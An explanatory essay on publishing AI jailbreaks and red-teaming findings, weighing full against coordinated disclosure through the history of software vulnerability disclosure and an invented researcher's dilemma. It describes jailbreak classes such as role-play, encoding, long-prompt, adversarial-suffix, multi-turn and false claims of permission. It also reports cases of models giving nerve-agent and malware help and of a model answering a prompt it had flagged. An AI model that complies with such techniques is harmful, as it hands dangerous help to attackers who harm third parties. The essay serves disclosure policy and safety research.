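# Publishing AI jailbreaks and red-teaming techniques: what past disputes over hacking research and teaching imply

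## What gets published when an attack on an AI system is published

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to produce what its safeguards are meant to block, such as working malware or help with a chemical weapon. Some people look for jailbreaks for sport, some for crime, and some as red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Finders who mean well have to decide whether to publish, how much, and when. Security researchers have faced that decision for decades, since an accurate account of how to break a program helps both the people who repair it and the people who want to break in. How far their answers apply to AI depends on what the finder releases and how closely a jailbreak resembles a software flaw.

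### How safeguards block requests, and how jailbreaks get past them

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer typed requests. Some of what they learn could help people do harm, so developers add safeguards in layers. They train the model to decline dangerous requests, and they add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the safeguards on one of its Claude models, describes both layers and a third, the analysis of past usage for signs of misuse.

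Classifiers can't easily distinguish defenders from attackers, because a defender looking for security holes in a company's code types much the same words as an intruder. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. This blocks some ordinary work, but it also means that many jailbreaks only unblock requests within the margin and give an attacker little of use. Anthropic calls these jailbreaks minor. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak, the kind developers fear most, works across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and expects a steady supply of minor jailbreaks and some narrow ones.

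The threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal" is a convention. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biology or cyberattacks. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations of mostly public techniques on four leading models. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated cost of $58 and $278 each for an attacker who has their tools. Of 500 combinations that an experienced red-teamer picked by hand, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini.

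Neither search found any for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That is good evidence of a real difference between makers and poor evidence of safety, since the tests left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. By early August Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, could point to a universal jailbreak that had drawn cyberattack help from GPT-5.6 Sol. (Gleave heads FAR.AI.)

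### Eight things a finder can release

"Publishing a jailbreak" can mean anything from one sentence to a semester of teaching.

| What the finder releases | What a defender gets | What an attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that a jailbreak exists | A reason to test; for customers and lawmakers, a fact about the product | Word that a search will pay off, and on which model |
| Its class, such as role-play or encoding | A direction for testing and retraining | A direction for the search |
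| The method | Enough to reproduce the attack and block its variants | Enough to write fresh prompts, given some skill |
| Working prompts | An exact test case | Something to paste in, until the maker blocks it |
| Automated attack code | Repeatable tests after every update | Fresh prompts in bulk, with little skill |
| A red-team dataset: many attack prompts, often with the model's answers | Training material for classifiers and a common yardstick | A stock of prompts to try, and perhaps harmful answers |
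| The harmful outputs | Proof of how serious the jailbreak is | The dangerous information itself, with no jailbreak needed |
| A course | People able to test and defend models | The skill to find new jailbreaks after the old ones stop working |

The rows can't be ranked simply from safe to dangerous, because the danger changes after release. On the day of release, a working prompt is usually more dangerous than a description of the method. But makers tend to block exact prompts that circulate widely, and Timm and colleagues expected copied prompts to work poorly for that reason. They took the underlying mechanisms from public sources and built new prompts around them. This suggests that a method stays useful to an attacker longer than any one prompt does, unless the maker does not block the prompt. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier model from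 the Chinese company DeepSeek worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

If a dataset of attack prompts is public, a developer can train a model on it until the model passes the test, and learn little about how the model would handle new prompts. This is one reason why MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, kept its own attack prompts private. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of known attacks on eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so the maker cannot recall or update the copies. The attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from about 11% to 19%. The paper gives that result, the broad classes of attack and the scoring rules, but only authorised auditors and trusted researchers can get the prompts, templates, transformation procedures and code. JailbreakBench, an older public benchmark,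 instead requires open attack materials so that others can reproduce the results.

Careful people disagree even about the first row of the table. Maple and colleagues did not publish how each model did on each type of harm. Their immediate reason was that they could not yet give margins of error, but for mass-casualty weapons they expect never to publish anything more detailed than figures pooled across all the models. Timm and colleagues named the models and gave a count for each domain. They warn that terrorists refused by one model could try others. A ranking by domain gives such people some help in choosing a model, but it also puts pressure on the developers of the lowest-ranked models, which pooled figures cannot do. Both groups withheld the operational detail. FAR.AI gives its unredacted report on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.

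Barton-Cooper and Gleave draw a similar line. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential and let finders describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable delay. The method and the code, in the middle of the table, are therefore most open to dispute.

### How far a jailbreak resembles a software vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of it. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security practitioners' newsletter Resilient Cyber, treats a jailbreak as the AI equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability. The analogy is fair for everyday purposes, because in both cases somebody finds a way round a protection, the maker would like to hear first, and other people can copy the trick. It fits poorly on how the problem is repaired and who gets hurt. Ownership, labelling and the spread of jailbreaks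 between products cause less trouble for the analogy than the arguments about them suggest.

A software flaw is the responsibility of whoever supplies the code. The chipmaker NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a jailbroken model is working as trained, and that the failure belongs to the surrounding application, which let a hostile query through. This makes sense where one firm trains a model and another builds a product on it, but it settles little for ChatGPT or Claude, where one company trains the model, runs the classifiers and sells the service. Some AI vendors disclaim responsibility anyway. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of vendors' disclosure policies, found that the policies commonly name jailbreaks, but that seven vendors exclude an "attack" resulting from expected model behaviour. Those vendors are choosing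 what to take responsibility for, as software makers once did. Responsibility is really divided only with open-weight models, because everyone who downloads the model runs a separate copy.

A repaired AI safeguard works most of the time, whereas a software patch can close a hole completely. After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted more false alarms in routine coding as a result. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) had already noted that a flaw in a machine-learning model has to meet a statistical threshold before it counts as one. Google holds that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort across disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of them. If Google is right, there is no clear point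 at which to end an embargo, the limited period in which a reported flaw is kept from the public.

Open-weight models make this harder. Flaws in software that no longer receives updates still get published, which is a partial precedent. But the owner of an outdated router wants it to be secure and can replace it, while someone who downloads a model to misuse it wants the jailbreak to keep working.

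A jailbreak that works on one maker's product often works on others. The CERT Coordination Center, a long-established clearinghouse for software flaws, described two such jailbreaks in its advisory *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One affected eight makers' services and the other affected seven, each with almost the same wording. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that transfer depends on how strong the jailbreak is and how similar the two models' internal representations are. Someone who finds a jailbreak therefore has to test it on each model to know which makers are affected.

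Telling several AI companies about one jailbreak is the kind of task security coordinators have long handled. Software flaws usually spread because products share code, which rival AI models mostly do not. But a flaw in a shared standard also puts every product that follows it at risk, so coordinators have to tell many suppliers at once.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly disclosed software flaw a number, so that everyone can refer to the same thing. It is unclear whether jailbreaks qualify. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a vulnerability can be any behaviour that allows the violation of a security policy, which seems to include jailbreaks. Another rule says that getting past "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count, which describes beating a safety classifier well. A third forbids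 rejecting a flaw solely because the product is AI. A CVE Program working group (2025) surveyed its members on which AI cases deserve a number and got mixed answers. OpenAI (2025), which assigns CVE numbers for its own products, excludes jailbreaks.

NVIDIA objects that a number should identify a discrete weakness that somebody can fix, whereas all models are open to this kind of attack. That is a reason not to give a number to "language models can be jailbroken", but it has less force against numbering one technique that works on Grok 4.5 and fails on Claude Fable 5. In any case, what is missing is mostly record-keeping. The CERT Coordination Center gave its two jailbreaks a number in its own series. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a severity rating in November 2026, modelled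 on the one for software.

A software exploit typically harms the system it attacks by stealing or altering data or taking the service down. After a jailbreak, the chatbot keeps working normally, and the danger comes from what the attacker has learned or obtained. The eventual victims may never have used the product, so they have no update to install. Blocking the jailbreak later also doesn't take back an answer that someone has already copied.

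The harm also depends on uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with the method beyond what existing tools already allow. In the Amazon case, Anthropic found that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities as the jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic also gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a widely used piece of software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would add nothing because every scanner detects the flaw. Ordinary software bugs are different, because one that lets strangers into a hospital's records stays dangerous however many other such bugs there are.

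### One researcher, four models

In an invented case, Joan Petrie, a university lecturer in computer security, finds a universal jailbreak that works on three companies' hosted models and one open-weight model. She uses ordinary customer accounts to find it, and their terms forbid this sort of probing.

The first company accepts reports from anyone and lets finders publish on an agreed date. The second pays a bounty, but only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to reveal what they found, even after it is fixed. The third excludes jailbreaks from its reporting programme and offers an email address instead, which sends Petrie an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe real counterparts of all three. The open-weight model's developer answers politely and can improve the next version, but thousands of copies of this one are already on other people's machines.

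Petrie has a paper that explains the method, with code that automates it. She also has a dataset of 600 prompts and the models' answers, a few of which a chemist has advised her not to show anybody. Next term she is due to teach thirty students, several of them foreign nationals, how to attack AI models. The conference deadline is six weeks away. She will never publish if she waits until every affected model is safe, but if she publishes once the first company has its fix, the method will still work on the open-weight copies and perhaps on the third company's model.

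## The case for publishing attack methods in full

Advocates of full disclosure would tell Petrie to publish in time for her conference. Full disclosure means publishing a flaw with all its technical detail, without waiting for the maker to fix it. Advocates argue that secrecy protects makers more than users, that attackers often know about a flaw already, and that makers fix it only when it is publicized. They developed these arguments for software in the 1990s, and people who post jailbreaks still rely on them.

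### Bugtraq and the full-disclosure movement

Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in 1993 so that anyone could share security flaws and discuss how to fix them, according to Synack's *From subversives to CEOs*. Until then, such details had gone only to people "deemed worthy", according to a defence of full disclosure published by USENIX (1999), an association of computing professionals. Critics had predicted that arming hackers would bring chaos. The USENIX essay correctly noted that the internet had not collapsed, but that is a low standard for success.

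Around 2000 the security expert Marcus Ranum was still complaining that full disclosure was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", meaning people with little skill who run attack tools written by others. But Elias Levy, a moderator of Bugtraq, told the same reporter, in ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws*, that full disclosure had gone from an extreme view to the accepted one in ten years. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy". Levy thought the alternative was an "information cartel". He told SecurityFocus (2001) that limiting the details suited vendors because it made them look better to their customers. By July 2002 some Bugtraq readers felt that the list had got worse, and they started a rival called Full-Disclosure. In their announcement, preserved as openSUSE's *New security mailing list..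 full-disclosure* (2002), they promised "unfettered, and unmoderated discussions".

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier answered Culp in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001) and gave the reasoning in more detail a few years later in *Debating Full Disclosure*. He wrote that full disclosure is "a damned good idea" because secrecy protects users only if hackers can't find the flaw themselves and the company is willing to spend money on a flaw its customers have never heard of. He thought neither was true. In *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome* (2008), he added that secrets leak and that companies make their products only as secure as customers know to ask for. A company gains nothing by spending more on security if customers can't tell a secure product from an insecure one.

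Schneier once wrote that full disclosure is "the only thing that forces vendors to fix security problems". Shostack + Friends Blog's *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) replied that it is the threat of disclosure that forces them. This seems more accurate, and it weakens the case for publishing immediately, since someone who finds a flaw can give the company a month's notice and still threaten to publish. But the threat is credible only if some people carry it out.

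The movement never agreed on how much detail "full" meant. According to the USENIX essay, full disclosure was not about publishing specific exploits, but SecurityFocus's own mailing list sometimes included source code with the description of a flaw. Someone who explains a jailbreak but withholds the code can therefore claim to belong to the tradition, as can someone who posts everything.

### Pliny the Liberator

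The best-known person who posts everything, or did until recently, is a pseudonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and about four hours later Pliny posted a working jailbreak prompt on the social network X. Until OpenAI blocked it, anyone could paste it into ChatGPT and get things the model normally refused, such as explicit lyrics or an attempt at a diagnosis from an X-ray. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, Pliny said that he hates being told he can't do something, and that he wants people to see what AI can really do and to realise that guardrails are "relatively fruitless endeavors". He also considers public jailbreaking a "public service", because it finds dangerous weaknesses so that developers can patch them.

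The last two reasons don't fit together well. Pliny said in the same interview that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks, and that a few retries or a couple of changed words would get one working again. If so, his posts informed the public without making the models much safer.

Pliny has been consistent about openness, even when money was at stake. Anthropic offered a $30,000 bounty for breaking its safeguards, and he declined to take part after a dispute that included his demand for open data, according to the hosts' notes to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast episode from December 2025. The notes describe the attitude of BT6, the 28-member hacker collective he leads, as "if you can't open-source the data, we're not interested". In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since 2019, and said they did about as well as one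 of its hosted models on standard tests of jailbreak resistance. It also announced a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks. Gülen (2025), in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1*, reported that Pliny instead posted screenshots within hours of the models giving instructions for a nerve agent and for malware, which probably hurt his chances of a prize. By then more than 10,000 people had starred his public archive of jailbreak prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

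In 2024 Pliny could say that AI companies had warned him but never banned him. OpenAI did later ban him, and then reinstated him.

Pliny's next big claim led to a dispute about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, he announced that he had "liberated" it and posted screenshots of answers on cyberattacks, chemistry and explosives. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, accepted the claim, but Anthropic disputed it. The company told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*) that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that anyone could find. It said Pliny had got the model to stop refusing, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses.

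Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging its own product, and screenshots aren't enough to check its judgment. An outsider would need the prompts, the complete answers and some way to tell which model wrote them.

Publicity could also lead to a model being withdrawn from everyone, which the mailing lists of the 1990s had not prepared anyone for. On 12 June Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for every customer after a US government directive. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, blamed Pliny's post, but that is probably wrong. Anthropic's statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, describes a different technique, in which someone asked the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Still, a jailbreak of some kind had led to the suspension. On 24 July Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak and declined to release it, for fear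 of "more model bans".

His stated reason was about governments, so he was not conceding anything to people who worry about terrorists. But it weakens the old argument, which assumed that embarrassment would lead a company to repair its product. If embarrassment leads a government to withdraw the product, someone who wants AI to be freely available has a reason to keep quiet. Withholding also left the public with a claim it could not check. Something similar happened in 2006, when two researchers showed a security conference a video of an attack on an Apple laptop instead of demonstrating it live. Schneier (2006) titled his post *Faux Disclosure*, another writer's name for this practice.

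### How much detail the arguments justify

Defenders of full publication appeal to accountability, reproducibility and free inquiry, often together. These arguments deserve separate treatment, because someone who accepts one of them may still have no reason to publish working code.

Accountability means that customers and lawmakers should find out when a product is less safe than its maker claims. For that they need the name of the model, the kind of harm and some proof, but rarely the full method. FAR.AI's leaderboard embarrassed xAI and Google by publishing counts of universal jailbreaks without the prompts. A vivid demonstration does help, though. *Anti hacking method of full disclosure under attack*, a column by the team behind the security handbook *Hacking Exposed*, reported that many readers had used its material to convince their bosses to take security seriously. If the maker denies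 the problem, as Anthropic did in June, the finder has to show more, but could show it to an independent tester. That raises a new version of Levy's complaint about cartels, because somebody has to choose the tester and the public has to trust the choice.

Reproducing a result requires publishing much more. When a developer reports that a thousand attacks failed, readers need to see the attacks to tell whether the model was strong or the attacks were weak. Anyone checking the result needs the prompts, the code, the model version and the scoring rule. They also need the number of attempts, because the same prompt can fail twice and work on the third try.

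Hall's figures show how a fixed stock of attacks can be used to compare successive models. His company, 0DIN, runs a bug bounty for AI and tries every known jailbreak in its catalogue on each new model. It found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. This looks like progress, and it suggests that Pliny's remark about patches is out of date, at least for Anthropic's models. However, the suspension cut the last test short, and a count doesn't show how dangerous the 11 were. 0DIN also sells a scanning tool and holds the catalogue itself, so outsiders have to take the numbers on trust. Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database* is an open alternative that lists attacks from research papers and the models each one affected.

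The argument from reproducibility supports publishing methods, prompts and code, but not harmful answers, since anyone with the prompts can produce those again. Once a company has blocked a prompt or retired a model, though, nobody can rerun the original experiment. Only a downloaded copy stays the same, which awkwardly means that experiments are easiest to reproduce on the models that nobody can repair.

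Free inquiry is the claim that people may study and discuss a technology without its maker's permission. Pliny invokes it when he talks of "freedom of information". Letting in people without credentials has some value. According to the Latent Space notes, hackers took it for granted that a model could be worn down over several turns of conversation years before academics wrote papers about it, and a vetting committee might not have admitted those hackers. But having the right to publish doesn't give someone a reason to do it. Petrie could insist that nobody may stop her and still decide to leave the code out. The argument is strongest for explanations of why a class of attack works, which are ordinary science, and weaker for material such as a nerve agent recipe, which teaches nobody anything about language models.

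### Petrie and the flaw nobody can fix

On this view, Petrie should submit her paper and code by the deadline, name all four models, and refuse the bounty that comes with a non-disclosure agreement. She might send the companies a copy as a courtesy, but she wouldn't wait for replies. Her 600 prompts should go online, and the course should go ahead. She can withhold the few answers that worried the chemist, because they aren't needed for accountability or reproducibility, although Pliny's gpt-oss screenshots suggest that he would be less careful.

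Then there is the open-weight model. Full disclosure promises that publicity will bring a repair, and nobody can repair the copies already downloaded.

Security researchers do publish flaws of this kind. In June 2026 a group called Paradigm Shift released usbliter8, an exploit for a hardware flaw in iPhones that still ran Apple's latest software (TechSpot, *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years*, 2026). A month later a judge ordered the exploit taken offline, but the suit was over stolen trade secrets (Chawake, *usbliter8 lawsuit forces 'unpatchable' iPhone hack offline*, 2026). The usual defence of such a release is that owners who know about the flaw can buy a newer phone, but the victims of an AI jailbreak cannot protect themselves this way.

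A better reply from defenders of publication is that the method gives attackers little they don't already have. Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, without a jailbreak. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested for this with what it called "worst-case fine-tuning" in biology and cyberattacks, and judged that the models stayed below its high-risk threshold. Many attackers don't need clever methods either. Cisco's security research group, Talos, read prompt logs recovered from attackers' machines in 2026 and found no sophisticated tricks. According to Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, the attackers mostly just told the model that they had permission. If the safeguards on open-weight models are this weak, governments and customers ought to know before the next model is released.

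This reply is fairly convincing for open-weight models but much less so for the best-defended hosted ones. Simply claiming to have permission works only on models that accept the claim, and a method that works on the others is more useful to an attacker. Such methods have also become harder to find. Pliny needed an afternoon in 2024. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a red-teamer whose group has tested safeguards with most of the leading labs, reported that the group had broken every frontier model it tried, but that doing so now took dedicated engineering. The harder a jailbreak is to find, the less likely it is that criminals already have it, and the more posting it helps them.

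Building a jailbreak from published techniques doesn't change this much. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* describes a universal jailbreak that its finder built entirely from such techniques. By the reasoning used on the mailing lists, it was nearly public already. The finder still withheld the prompt, and worried that even a high-level description might let someone rebuild it, because the combination was new. Petrie's method probably adds little on the open-weight model but may add a good deal on the three hosted ones, and she can't publish it for the open-weight model alone.

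## The case for telling developers first and publishing after a deadline

Most security professionals would advise Petrie to tell the companies first and set a deadline for publishing. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the product's maker and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The maker can work on a fix while most attackers don't know about the flaw, and the public eventually finds out even if the maker has done nothing. AI companies have adopted parts of this arrangement, but often without the deadline, which leaves them little reason to fix flaws quickly.

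### From report to advisory

The finder first sends the maker a report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The maker confirms that someone has read the report, then validates it by reproducing the flaw and judging how serious it is. While engineers work on a fix, both sides keep the flaw secret, an arrangement called an embargo. The embargo ends when an advisory is published. This is a public notice that identifies the product, the flaw and the remedy, and usually credits the finder, which is the only reward many finders receive.

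The May 2026 terms of Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws in its software, set out much the same order. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, confirm whether the flaw is real, fix it as far as it can, and credit the finder in any public notice if the finder agrees.

A finder who gets no answer, or who has to reach many makers, can go to a coordinator. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this work since 1988, when a self-copying program, the Morris worm, spread across the early internet. It has also handled a few jailbreaks. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes one that Dave Kuszmar reported to CERT/CC, which told OpenAI about it on 16 December 2024. CERT/CC staff reproduced the attack. Several times in a row, ChatGPT removed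 their prompt with a notice that it broke the usage policies, but still answered it. CERT/CC published the advisory on 30 January 2025, 45 days after telling OpenAI. The advisory credited Kuszmar, reported that OpenAI had mitigated the problem, and described the technique without printing a prompt.

Jailbreaks are harder to validate than most bugs, because a model that stops refusing may still give an attacker nothing useful. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cyberattack jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. Graders consider how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do (its "uplift"), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak with no uplift scores 0. For any other jailbreak, graders may use their judgment to raise the total but not to lower it.

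The last of those questions makes the score depend on whether the technique has been disclosed. A technique gets full marks for availability if it is already public, and can get none if a trusted finder keeps it confidential. This is a reasonable way to measure danger, but it makes a flaw look less urgent while the finder is keeping it confidential, which is when the finder most wants the company to act.

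### How the deadline became the compromise

In its early years CERT/CC generally withheld the details of a flaw until the software's maker had a fix. A slow maker could therefore leave its customers uninformed indefinitely, which was one of the complaints behind Bugtraq. In 2000 people on both sides moved towards a time limit. The hacker Rain Forest Puppy circulated a policy that gave makers five working days to reply before the finder went public. CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. It allowed exceptions, such as when attackers were already using the flaw or when the repair meant changing a standard.

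The best-known deadline belongs to Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, including its competitors'. It gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. Under the policy it adopted in 2021, if a maker ships a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. If the maker misses the deadline, the team doesn't wait the extra 30 days. In July 2025 the team also began to announce, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which company has to fix it and when the 90 days run out, without giving any technical details.

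Two international standards helped make the routine an ordinary business practice. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a company should receive reports and publish advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it should investigate and repair a flaw internally. Neither specifies a number of days, so a company can follow both and still take a very long time.

The deadline was a compromise. Makers lost the power to keep a flaw secret indefinitely, and advocates of full disclosure accepted that users would spend some weeks exposed to a flaw they hadn't heard of. A standing deadline, such as 90 days for every company, is also easier to defend than a demand made case by case, because telling one company to fix something by March "or else" sounds like blackmail. Anthropic's bounty terms rule out threats of that kind.

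The length of a deadline depends on a guess about how long a flaw will stay secret. Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in other people's software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline for makers from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from January 2027. The 90-day deadline was based on the assumption that nobody else would find the same flaw for months. Anthropic now sees more flaws found independently, because different AI models increasingly turn up the same bugs. If a maker doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Makers still get only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw, and they can get more time if the repair involves critical infrastructure or a shared specification.

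In the same post, Anthropic admits that some serious reports had passed its 90-day deadline without publication, and it gives those makers another 30 days. So deadlines slip even when the finder is a large company with a written policy, and each slip makes the next deadline less believable. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported that makers had released fixes for five flaws that the firm Alt Security had identified publicly, while many of the dozens it had reported privately were still waiting for fixes. This doesn't establish that publicity gets flaws fixed, because the firm may have gone public with those five because the fixes were ready.

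Embargoes are most fragile when many companies share them. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates web addresses into numbers, and got the main suppliers to release patches on the same day. The details leaked within two weeks, before he had planned to present them. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026), who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, saw the same conditions in the October 2026 disclosure of two critical flaws in the programming language PHP. She expects AI to bring many more such cases. OpenAI says in *Patch the Planet* that it spent two months coordinating the response, so that protections were ready before the announcement. During that time two firms separately found the flaws, one of them with an OpenAI model. TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) that word of the flaws still got out early.

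### How AI researchers took it up

By 2023, researchers were warning AI companies before they published attacks. In July of that year, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which describes a program that automatically searches for a string of characters that can be added to a request to stop a model from refusing it. They had already told the companies whose hosted models they attacked, and they cautioned that some of the paper's examples would probably stop working. They also released the code.

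In April 2024, after briefing other AI developers in confidence, Anthropic published *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, about an attack that uses very long prompts. The company argued that somebody else would probably discover the attack soon, and that the models of the time did not yet pose catastrophic risks. Anthropic now uses the first argument to justify shortening its software disclosure deadlines. The second is harder to rely on in 2026, when the company uses its strongest classifiers to protect Fable 5 because of what the model could help an attacker do.

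In both cases the finders chose the date themselves and knew whom to contact. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes three measures for people without such contacts: a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers, and a shared system for passing a report to everyone it affects.

Part of that system now exists. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends a finder's report straight into CERT/CC's process. It saves the finder from looking up eight different addresses, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it early-stage and point out that it depends on AI companies choosing to engage. A company that ignores reports sent to it directly can also ignore those that come through CERT/CC.

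On 30 June 2026, after the government-ordered suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic announced a programme specifically for jailbreaks and a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The programme runs on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, and takes reports of jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who are critical of most company schemes, find this one much more open than usual. Anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Finders may report the same jailbreak to other companies, and may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and leaves out chemical and biological weapons, for which finders must still apply to a closed bounty.

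Coordinating the timing is easy when both sides are reasonable, but it is less clear what should happen when they can't agree. The terms of Anthropic's bounty for ordinary software flaws, which directs jailbreak reports to an email address instead, favour Anthropic because finders may not reveal even that a flaw exists until the company gives written permission. The terms refer finders to HackerOne's general guidelines but set no deadline of their own. Yet when Anthropic finds a flaw in somebody else's product, it will soon allow 30 or 45 days. If that is fair to a volunteer who maintains free software, it is hard to see why Anthropic should get longer. The company could reply that retraining a classifier is less predictable than patching code. But its own policy is to agree a longer timetable when repairs are slow, and it could offer finders the same arrangement.

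### Companies that don't take reports

With most AI products, someone who finds a flaw doesn't get the chance to negotiate a publication date with the vendor. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study for the USENIX Security 2026 conference, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. It found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Jailbreaks came up eleven times in the policies, with three vendors accepting them and eight excluding them. Vendors excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements by a model) more often than any other problem. By contrast, when policies described AI flaws in traditional terms, such as unauthorised access to data, they treated them as eligible 91% of the time.

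The 36% figure overstates the problem for someone like Petrie. The sample includes many firms that sell data-analysis platforms, and 68% of those firms had no channel. Only 8% of companies that provide the models themselves had none. The researchers also stopped collecting policy changes in August 2025, before Anthropic's jailbreak programme existed. Petrie does have a channel, but it doesn't cover jailbreaks.

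Google excludes jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and may be infeasible to prevent fully. The first reason makes sense in ordinary web security, where an attack that people can run only on themselves harms nobody else. It doesn't apply to a user who wants help with a weapon, because the likely victim is someone else. The second reason is probably true, but Anthropic shares that view and accepts reports anyway. A company that can't stop every jailbreak still benefits from hearing about the ones people have found. Google has also joined Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft in drafting the severity scale, which suggests that it sees some value in grading individual jailbreaks.

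Google directs people to the reporting tools inside its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe answers and a form for unlawful content. They could not use either to describe a method rather than a single bad answer, and they received no assurance that Google would act.

Barton-Cooper had even less success with xAI. The company's bounty program excludes problems with its models but gives an email address for reporting them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak and received only an automatic reply. The report included screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The lack of a further reply may have been an accident, though xAI's model also did worst in FAR.AI's tests nine months later.

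Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some of the silence is deliberate. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew about the danger, which a victim's lawyers could later use to argue negligence. This motive is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains what happened at xAI. Any software company would have the same motive, yet most large ones accept reports.

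A coordinator can publish even when most developers don't respond. The CERT Coordination Center did so with the two jailbreaks that worked almost unchanged across seven or eight services. It told five developers on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X, which then offered Grok, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, 50 days after telling the first five and 17 days after telling X. Six of the seven sent no statement, and DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture. According to the advisory, various developers had still changed their services to block the jailbreaks, so a developer that doesn't respond to the coordinator may still be working on the problem.

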